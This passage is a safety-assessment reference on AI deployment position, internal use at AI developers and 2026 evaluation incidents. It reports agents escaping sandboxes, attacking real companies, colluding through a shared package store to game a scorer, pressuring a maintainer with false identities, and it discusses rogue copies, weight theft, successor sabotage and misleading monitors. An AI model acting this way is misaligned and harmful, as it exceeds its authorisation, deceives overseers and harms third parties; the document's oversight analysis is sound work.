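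The method is quick and uses evidence that deployers can produce themselves. But it finds only the permissions involved in mistakes somebody thought to test. After the two removals, the assistant can still read at all three levels and access all three networks. A system that can read from one network and save to another connects them, whether or not any test question covers it. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks have coverage gaps and offer the method as a complement to fuller threat modelling. They also assume that the deployer can enforce the restrictions.

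### What other lists include

According to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, common scenarios of loss of control have two requirements: a system has capabilities that can undermine human control, and it uses them to do so. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. They pick out three features of that environment:

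- criticality, the importance of the systems or processes that the AI interacts with, such as energy grids or cloud platforms;
- access, the resources and channels through which it can affect the world;
- permissions, its authorisations to take specific actions, such as running code or making payments.

Access is close to what Apollo calls affordances, and it explicitly includes personal conversations with users, so even a chatbot has some. Criticality is broader than Apollo's test for high stakes because it depends only on how important the systems are. A payroll system could be critical in the report's sense because it is important to everyone it pays. But staff may have days to catch an error before payments go out, so the system could lack Apollo's second mark, the tendency of failures to spread faster than people can respond.

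The similarity between the two frameworks shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because Bengio and colleagues credit the three features to the report by Stix and colleagues, and Charlotte Stix is also in Bengio's writing group.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the chairs who drafted its safety chapter. The chapter applies to models, not to the systems other companies build from them. But its signatories accept that they should consider the system's architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that providers must consider sources of risk besides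 capabilities, including the model's propensities and affordances.

Any inventory should include computing resources. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps has produced particularly large gains on complex tasks. A deployer who raises that allowance may therefore make a system more capable without giving it a new tool or authorisation. Apollo's procedure sets aside both capabilities and propensities. Even with an architecture diagram, a list of software and a computing budget, an assessor wouldn't know which actions the operator has authorised.

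Oversight is not one of Apollo's three components or the three features in the 2026 report, though both discuss it elsewhere. Stix and colleagues warn that permissions can reduce oversight, since a system permitted to run any code on a machine can do so without the user's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues discuss monitoring under mitigations. Treating oversight separately makes sense if it is a remedy that people apply once they know what a system can reach and do. But an assessor who recorded only access and permissions could describe two systems identically even if a person approved each change one of them made and nobody checked the other's work until the end of the month. The second system could do damage for a month before anyone noticed.

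An inventory should therefore record who checks the system's actions, whether they check before or after an action takes effect, and whether they can stop or reverse it. It should also record what makes the check happen. OpenAI trained its web agent Operator to ask for the user's consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. Stix and colleagues describe an incident in which a user told Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought something without asking. "The user approves purchases" would have been a false entry in Operator's inventory, because the approval depended on the agent asking for it.

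### One coding agent in three positions

The table below describes an invented coding agent in three deployments, all using the same model. The rows follow Apollo's order, with extra rows for inherited access, combinations and oversight.

| | Chat only | Sandbox with one repository | Developer's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and use | A website where a programmer asks for code | An isolated machine where the agent fixes bugs in one product | The computers where an AI developer trains its models, and where the agent runs experiments |
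| High stakes? | Depends on what the programmer is building | Depends on what the product controls | Yes, because the work is AI research |
| Affordances | The conversation and whatever the programmer pastes into it | A copy of the product's code, a command line and a website for downloading software packages | Research code, processors, shared storage, the internal network and model weights |
| Permissions granted | Answer questions | Edit files, run code on the isolated machine and propose changes | Edit experiments, launch jobs and read weights |
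| Access it may inherit | The programmer's own rights, if the programmer runs its code | Passwords left in the code, and the rights of the software that automatically tests proposed changes | The rights of the account that runs its jobs |
| Combinations to check | Writing code and persuading the programmer to run it unread | Reading private code and contacting an outside website | Reading weights and launching jobs, or reading weights and reaching an outside machine |
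| Oversight | The programmer may read the code before running it | A colleague approves changes before they enter the product, but nobody watches each command | Staff review results, and a monitor checks job logs after the jobs have started |

The agent has almost no permissions in the chat window, but if the programmer works on the cluster and pastes the agent's code into a job there, the code runs with the programmer's rights. The protection from the chat window then depends on how carefully the programmer reads the code, which the agent can influence by explaining it persuasively. An assessor who inspected only the website would miss this route to the cluster.

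The agent can contact a website from inside its sandbox to download packages, and the requests it sends could carry private code out. Whether they can in practice depends on how the operator has set up the connection, which the description "sandbox with package access" doesn't specify. The automatic tests are another way out of the sandbox, because a proposed change may run on the company's test machines before any colleague has approved it. If those machines hold passwords for the live product, the approval comes too late to protect them.

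Permission to read model weights may be the most dangerous entry for the cluster, even though it looks the mildest. Reading a file is usually safer than editing it because reading can't damage it, but reading weights is most of what a thief needs, since whoever holds them can run and alter the model. An agent that can read weights and also launch jobs might start a second copy of itself without the instructions and monitors that surround the first. The developer also trains and supervises its other models on the cluster, so interference there could affect them too.

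The cluster also supplies things that the model might have been unable to get for itself. Bengio and colleagues report that, in tests from 2025, models could not reliably complete important steps in replicating themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Newer models may do better. Either way, an agent with permission to launch jobs on the cluster doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the developer has already provided the computers. A model's failure to pass those checks in a test is therefore not evidence that it couldn't replicate itself on the developer's cluster.

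The table describes only p, so it can't show by itself whether the agent has reached the critical point. A model that can barely write a working script could have everything in the third column and be unable to do much with it.

### Where inventories go wrong

Assessors can easily leave the row for inherited access blank, because nobody decided to grant that access. An administrator's records show what somebody requested and somebody else approved, but an agent that runs under an employee's account also gets that employee's other rights, perhaps including some from a project that ended years ago. If the agent can give instructions to another program or agent, it may be able to use that one's rights as well. The assessor should therefore list what the account can actually do and mark any affordance that could give the system others, because the form would otherwise show it as just one among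 many. Stix and colleagues mention access to cloud account creation and credential management, which would let a system allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

Another mistake is to consider the tools one at a time. File access and outgoing mail were each reasonable to give the email assistant, but it could leak the user's documents only because it had both. Combinations multiply quickly. The email assistant's eight entries form 28 pairs, and the classification assistant's 14 entries form 91, not counting groups of three. Stix and colleagues leave open which combinations of capabilities, propensities and features of position create more risk than the sum of their parts, so an assessor has no standard list of dangerous pairs to consult.

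Starting from the harm is usually easier. To look for leaks, for example, the assessor can list everything the system can read that must stay private in one column, and every way information can leave the system in another. Each path from the first column to the second is a possible leak. The assessor also has to check neighbouring systems, because an agent that can read secrets but cannot send anything out may share a folder with one that sends reports to customers.

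Even a complete inventory goes out of date. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes. Their examples for the email assistant are the deployer replacing its model with a more capable one and the user starting to receive more confidential mail. Neither change alters the assistant's permissions, so a company that reviews an agent only when somebody requests new access for it would miss both.

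Users can also change a system's position without telling anyone. Stix and colleagues consider letting the email assistant ask for further permissions as it works, for example to search old messages for background. They note that this could help some users but would be less safe if people accepted requests without thinking about the consequences. Such an assistant has, in effect, a permission to seek more permissions. Its inventory should include that permission and the most that a user could grant by clicking "allow", or it may be out of date soon after the assessor signs it.

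## Assessing a system used inside the company that built it

The coding agent's inventory looked worst on the developer's cluster, and positional accounts of AI danger use this kind of deployment as their main example. An AI system at a power company or in an army may be able to break more, but one that works inside the company that built it may have access to the tools the company would need to retrain or replace it if it turned out to be faulty.

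*AI Behind Closed Doors* defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Read strictly, this excludes a model that customers also use but that has much wider access inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes released models if their internal versions have more capability, more access or weaker filters. This wider definition better suits a positional account of danger, because such a model has a different position inside the company than outside it.

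The primer describes internal deployment in three layers:

- *Lower safeguards.* The internal system may have weaker safety constraints than the public one, and more permission to change code, run commands and use company resources. Staff may discover its capabilities by using it in their daily work before anyone has evaluated it thoroughly.
- *Privileged access.* Some people in the company can use a system that outsiders cannot, and other AI systems may be able to use it too.
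- *Privileged application.* The company gives the system especially valuable work, above all research on better AI.

"Privileged access" here means access to the AI system. The access that the system itself has to other things belongs to the first layer.

Some public evidence about the first layer has appeared since the primer came out. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic kept helpful-only snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and used one in a trial of how much AI helps people with virology protocols. This was reasonable, because testing a model that refuses to help would not measure how much it could help. Anthropic also describes a 24-hour review before the model's internal deployment, including checks for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), so weaker safeguards inside a company do not necessarily mean that a model goes unchecked.

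The third layer is the most worrying, according to the primer. A company can use an AI system to automate its research, use the results to build a better system, and then have that system take over the research. If one of these systems were a schemer, covertly pursuing its own goals, the primer suggests that it could modify training, hide copies of itself and gain power until people could no longer intervene. This scenario is hypothetical, but each step uses access that an automated researcher might need for its job.

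METR had argued three months earlier, in January 2025, that a model can endanger the public before its release. Dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology can harm outsiders while still in the laboratory, so governments require strong security much earlier than release, and METR wants the same for powerful AI. Testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer. METR recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it and test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. The argument establishes that release is too late a deadline, but not how capable a model must be before the earlier deadline matters.

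The gap between internal use and release varies. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after making it available to staff. They think the gap has recently shortened, but expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up research, because competitors could use them too. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a METR investigation later in 2026 found that Anthropic was using three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October.

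### Weights, successors and long runs

If the coding agent started an unmonitored second copy on the cluster, that copy would be a *rogue deployment*. Buck Shlegeris introduced the term in 2024, in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, for a deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures. A rogue *internal* deployment runs in the developer's own data centre, and the model, an employee or a hacker could start one.

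Shlegeris argues that unless an AI were vastly more capable than people, it would have to do a great deal of work to cause a catastrophe, giving its monitors many chances to notice. Starting a rogue deployment, in which a copy of the AI runs without those monitors, could take much less work, and the copy could then do the rest. Access to weights matters because it may shorten the part of a plan that the AI has to carry out under observation. A rogue copy inside the company is still easier to stop than one on somebody else's machines, because the company knows where its data centre is and can, at great expense, shut the whole thing down.

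Work on successor models creates a different problem because its effects can outlast the system that did it. If the coding agent corrupts some training data in May and the company withdraws the agent in June, a model trained on that data may still have the resulting fault in July. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call this "successor sabotage". Delaney and colleagues list training data, training code, evaluations and AI graders as possible targets, and warn that such changes could compound over time and be hard to detect.

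Shlegeris calls an agent tampering with its successor's training data the most compelling exception he has heard to his claim that catastrophes take many actions, since a few changes to the right data might be enough. But an agent can damage a successor much more easily than it can make the successor share its goals. A damaged model would probably perform badly, and somebody might investigate. The danger is greatest where the same agent also works on the tests the successor has to pass.

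Long unreviewed runs give an agent more time to act before anyone intervenes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. That figure is the time a skilled person would need for the task, not how long an agent ran unwatched. The Decoder reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption, but that the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Those figures are not specific to internal use.

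Research agents may run for much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. In a total of 800 hours, or nearly 90 per agent on average, they closed 97 per cent of the performance gap they were given. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. A company with results like these has an incentive to let its agents run for long periods.

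How long an agent runs matters less than what it can do before the first check. An agent that works for a week while a person approves each change has less opportunity to do damage than one that works unsupervised for an hour. For each kind of action, an assessor should therefore record the longest possible delay before a person or system could stop or reverse it. The monitor for the coding agent on the cluster reads job logs only after the jobs have started, so the delay could be as long as a job.

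METR notes that a model pursuing unintended goals could cause trouble even during training or fine-tuning, before the company regards it as finished. A model that trains with live tools can already affect real systems, so the training environment needs its own inventory of the model's permissions and affordances. This matters in practice, because AI agents hacked real systems in several incidents in 2026.

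### Thirty thousand agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on the scale of its internal deployment. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

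"Leads" here refers to the fifth of six levels on a scale that Anthropic used, created by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fifth level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic said that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured, so the 26 per cent measures work delegated to Claude under human supervision.

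The supervision is mostly automated. According to Anthropic, a monitor screens every action by the agents before it takes effect. The company analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system checks what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most pressing cases go to humans.

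A monitor that checks actions in advance is much better than no monitor, and better than reading logs afterwards. But a low rate of blocks could mean either that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses some of what they do. People also see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so human oversight depends heavily on whether the automated reviewers choose the right ones. If those reviewers tend to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, people may rarely see it.

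All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic built its measure of automation from internal work records, including Slack messages, and outsiders cannot reproduce it. Some of the company's choices make it look worse. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research, but CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that Anthropic had counted as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally, which lowered the safety share.

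METR provided a partial outside check by spending 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to staff and internal data. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That would be hard to reconcile with a roughly twofold speedup for the company unless other things were holding the work back or the staff were overestimating.

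METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can only partly check its conclusions. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could help other companies go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves an outside assessor relying on METR's judgement.

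### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

Anthropic has also published arguments that its models are safe enough to use. It began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, finalised in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The report was practice for assessing models that cross the company's policy threshold for automating AI research, which Opus 4 had not crossed. It assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered this risk "very low but not negligible" for both internal and external use.

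*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot, a six-month analysis that drew on hundreds of people and covered nine pathways to catastrophe. The usual approach to such an argument offers three grounds for safety: the model is incapable of the harm, it is aligned, or the developer can control it. These correspond closely to capability, propensity and position. Bowman found the approach inadequate for current models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. An assessor should therefore expect a real argument to combine the three grounds, and should find out how much it relies on each.

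Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, combines claims about propensity and capability. Its first two general claims are about propensity. One concerns prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models and on the incentives in training, and the other is that an alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This claim is about capability, but the report uses it to support the second.

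The report then considers eight specific pathways, and the table groups the main ones. The middle column gives this reference's own judgement of what an argument against each pathway must rest on once a model is capable enough to make a serious attempt. The general claims about propensity apply to every row.

| Pathway | What the safety argument rests on | What to check in the position |
|---|---|---|
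| Deliberately poor work on safety research | Propensity, because bad work can resemble honest failure | Whether anyone repeats important results independently |
| Corrupting the training of later models | Propensity and position | Whether the model's changes can reach a major training run without separate review |
| Copying its own weights out of the company | Position, and capability while the model cannot survive elsewhere | Whether any account that can read weights can also send them out |
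| A persistent rogue internal deployment | Position, and capability while the model cannot hide for long | Who can start jobs, and who accounts for the processors in use |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Mainly propensity | What access the customer has granted, and whether the customer monitors it |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Mainly propensity | Who relies on the model's advice, and what other sources they have |

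Anthropic kept the last two pathways in its broader risk report of February 2026. They show that a developer can only partly reduce risk by restricting where a model is used and what it may do. Anthropic can change what Claude is allowed to do on Anthropic's own cluster, but it has much less control over what another company or a ministry allows. In those deployments, it has to rely mainly on the model's behaviour and its customers' precautions.

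METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

Public use is good evidence of what a model can do, because a vast number of users try to get the most out of it. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do on the company's cluster. Few customers can give Claude access to its successor's weights, and a scheming model would have little reason to reveal itself in a chat window. Models that a company never releases provide no evidence from public use, so nobody could make this argument for the models behind much of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

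Evidence about propensity can also become less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of bad intentions. Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against this reasoning, which could teach them to write reasoning that looks acceptable to monitors. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how far this had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

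### From "very low" to "low"

The February report also covered the separate danger that automated research would lead to a catastrophe, and Anthropic rated this risk "very low" too. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

By the August report, the rating had become "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with that rating for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then. The system cards Anthropic publishes with its models show a similar change, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

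The faster pace of research is at least consistent with the new wording. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The post also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish acknowledged METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but pointed to its view that development could, by default, accelerate further.

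When a risk rating changes by one word, the deployer needs to know why it changed to decide how to respond. If the risk rose because the agents gained access, the company could remove some of that access. If it rose because a new model is harder to interpret, reducing the model's permissions would limit the damage it could do, but the company would still be unsure of its motives. If it rose because research now moves faster, each assessment goes out of date sooner, even when the company hasn't changed how any single agent is deployed or what it can do.

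The ratings also do not measure whether a deployment has reached the critical point. A model could pose a very low risk because it could not cause a catastrophe, or because it could but almost certainly would not. In the second case, the model and its position form a critical pair, and people are relying on the model's good motives. Anthropic's general claims about Opus 4.6 are mostly about propensity, so a "very low" rating would not by itself rule out the second case.

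### The coding agent in the IAPS table

Delaney and colleagues offer a template for reporting on internal use, intended to satisfy laws in California and New York as well as the EU's code. They ask about means, motive and opportunity, which are again close to capability, propensity and position. They credit the scheme to forthcoming work by METR, which explains why it resembles METR's own assessments. Their table has one row for misbehaviour by the AI and another for insiders, such as employees who misuse the model or steal it. The table below turns those rows into columns, and its last column applies the template to the invented coding agent.

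| | Evidence about the AI | Evidence about insiders | The coding agent on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on advanced benchmarks and research tasks, its real contribution to research, and its ability to reason covertly | How much more the model helps them than public models do, and how well it resists attempts to get round its safeguards | Can it complete long research tasks in this company's own code, and can it do something else at the same time without detection? |
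| Motive | Tests that offer an apparently unmonitored chance to misbehave, cheating on tasks, studies of its internal workings, and logs of misbehaviour | Vetting, records of security violations and statistics on managing insider risk | What has it done in realistic tests with weights and spare processors in reach? |
| Opportunity | Uses and permissions, monitoring, security tests, and tests of whether the controls hold | Access controls and the number of people at each level, logging, and defences against manipulation | What can its account really do, and how much could it do before the log monitor reacts? |

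Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of means to fail first, since models keep improving. The cluster agent's assessor should therefore set an early expiry date for any claim that the model is not good enough to do something. Arguments from lack of opportunity are strongest when testers regularly try to defeat the controls. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable and widely deployed model may have both the means and the opportunity.

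The template is less satisfactory on when to report. The developer first checks whether the system is riskier than anything it has released, for instance because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A single new tool does not normally count. The developer considers whether means, motive or opportunity has increased since the last report only after this first check. But a single new tool can connect the agent to an outside machine. Delaney and colleagues warn that small changes can add up, and they propose quarterly reports as a backstop. A quarter is a long time when an agent can act within seconds, so any change in its access to weights, training data or monitors should prompt a new assessment, however small the change seems.

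They also suggest that a developer show that internal use poses no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available systems already do. This is a sensible test of how much one company's deployment adds to the world's risk. It cannot establish that a pair is not critical, because that depends on what the model could do from its position, not on how that compares with other models.

### Which findings would be critical

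Suppose the assessor of the cluster agent finds that it could start an unmonitored copy of itself, but that the staff who keep track of the processors would notice within a day. This finding is serious because the company would have lost control of part of its cluster, and the copy might steal secrets or damage experiments. It would be critical only if, within that day, the copy could do something nobody could correct, or secure itself so well that the staff could no longer shut it down.

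Sending the weights outside the company is harder to judge, because the company may never get every copy back but the result is uncertain. Permanently losing control of a model is not in itself a catastrophe. If the escaped model could not earn money, keep its machines or resist people who went looking for it, the failure would be very serious but not critical. If it could go on to disempower people or cause an unrecoverable collapse, then its position inside the cluster was already critical, because it could reach the outside from there.

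When an agent can change training data, the danger depends on whether the company can recover from corrupted data. If a separate team can compare the agent's changes with a clean copy, and the company can retrain from that copy before anyone relies on the new model, the company would lose time and money. The agent's position could be critical if it also controls the checks and the successor trained on that data would be deployed where it could cause an uncorrectable catastrophe. An assessor who examined only the agent's own actions would miss this, because the harm would come through another model months later.

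The ability to switch off or mislead a monitor belongs in a separate category. It may do no damage by itself, but it invalidates every reassurance in the assessment that relied on the monitor. The assessor would have to reconsider whether staff would still notice the unmonitored copy within a day.

Findings about an agent's motives don't determine whether its position is critical. If the agent took model weights in a realistic test, the company would have an urgent reason to stop using it, even if its position was not critical. Perfect behaviour in a hundred tests would be a reason to think that the first critical try might go well, but a critical position would remain critical. A company that uses an agent in such a position should say openly that it is relying on the model's motives.

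An assessor can't tell from the invented inventory alone which description fits the cluster agent. If its model had roughly the abilities of the agents that METR examined in early 2026, the best public evidence would support "serious", because METR judged that those agents could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust. METR expected that to change within months, and Anthropic has since trained several more capable models. An assessor who finds one of these models running with the same permissions has to test its abilities on that cluster before reaching the same conclusion.

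## Checking the real environment against the intended one

Testing a model on the cluster also tests the inventory, because if the model reaches something listed as out of reach, the inventory was wrong. Several organisations found this kind of error in their own environments in 2026, mostly through security tests in which an AI agent has to break into a fictional target. By the time they noticed, agents had usually reached real companies or people.

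These tests are good evidence about position because the people running them decided beforehand what the agent should be able to reach. But they are a poor guide to ordinary use, because evaluators measure a model's full ability by turning off the filters that normally block hacking and then asking the model to hack.

### A connection nobody knew about

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into an invented company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompt stated that everything was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had misunderstood Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environments, and neither knew about the open connection.

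Three Claude models broke into three organisations. In four runs, Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

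The inventory for these tests would have wrongly listed no way of reaching the outside world. The permissions were also looser than they looked, because Anthropic's prompt didn't limit where Claude could search for the flag, presumably because there seemed to be nowhere else to search. The statement "You have no internet access" described the environment but didn't forbid anything, so when it turned out to be false, there was no rule against attacking whatever Claude found.

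Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. It searched 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that this search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as severe. So at least one of these environments had been open in January, six months before either company realised.

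Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the attack, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of its reruns.

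Claude could attack real companies because the connection was open, and its propensities help explain why it did. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, but Anthropic would not have learned how Mythos 5 behaves when it has reason to doubt that it is in a test.

### Twelve hundred isolated agents

At Anthropic, someone had left a connection open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out of their sandboxes. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct route to the internet, and OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally so that the sandboxes would not have to contact public sites.

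The agents all used the same package store, which did not separate its users' activity. An agent could see traces of other agents' downloads, and it could leave them notes using only its ordinary permission to install packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

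The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package store and used credentials that other people had left exposed online. OpenAI found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

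The agents were trying to pass the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of these appear to be impossible. These 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck tried to fool the automated scorer, which they thought would check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected.

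Wijk and colleagues' counts are estimates, because they spent only six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But their main finding doesn't depend on exact numbers, since even two agents exchanging notes would have contradicted OpenAI's description of the environment.

OpenAI had several chances to notice this earlier:

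- On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the package store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the agents using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
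- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found an administrator account that agents had created. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt store went live.

Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files only on 20 July, after another alert, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

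On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. This left them with much less to work out for themselves. The keys and code were not there in June, so an inventory of the environment made then would not have listed them.

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed both public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The confirmation alone doesn't establish whether a boundary failed or nobody had set one. That depends on what OpenAI intended the agent to access.

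### 122 runs with the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It wanted to learn what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so it let them download tools from the live internet and switched off the developers' hacking filters. The agents had to find a way into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. OpenAI, one of whose models took part, says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet.

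So AISI had listed the agents' affordances correctly but made an error about their permissions. It meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated network, but that limit was mainly the evaluators' intention, and no technical control enforced it on the open internet.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because someone was vigilant.

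AISI compared two versions of the simulated network using seven models. The following breakdown is based on its totals, with the 9 and the 44 calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The runs were not independent, so the observed rates of misbehavior, about a fifth of runs for Mythos 5 and a thirty-fifth for GPT-5.6 Sol, are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs,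 but these are too few to show that those models would not misbehave. A model that misbehaved at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would have a better than one-in-four chance of completing 44 independent runs without incident, and each of the five models had only a share of the 44.

Conditions also varied between runs. An error in some prompts led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by exceeding its remit. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to do this, but some agents exceeded their remit even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

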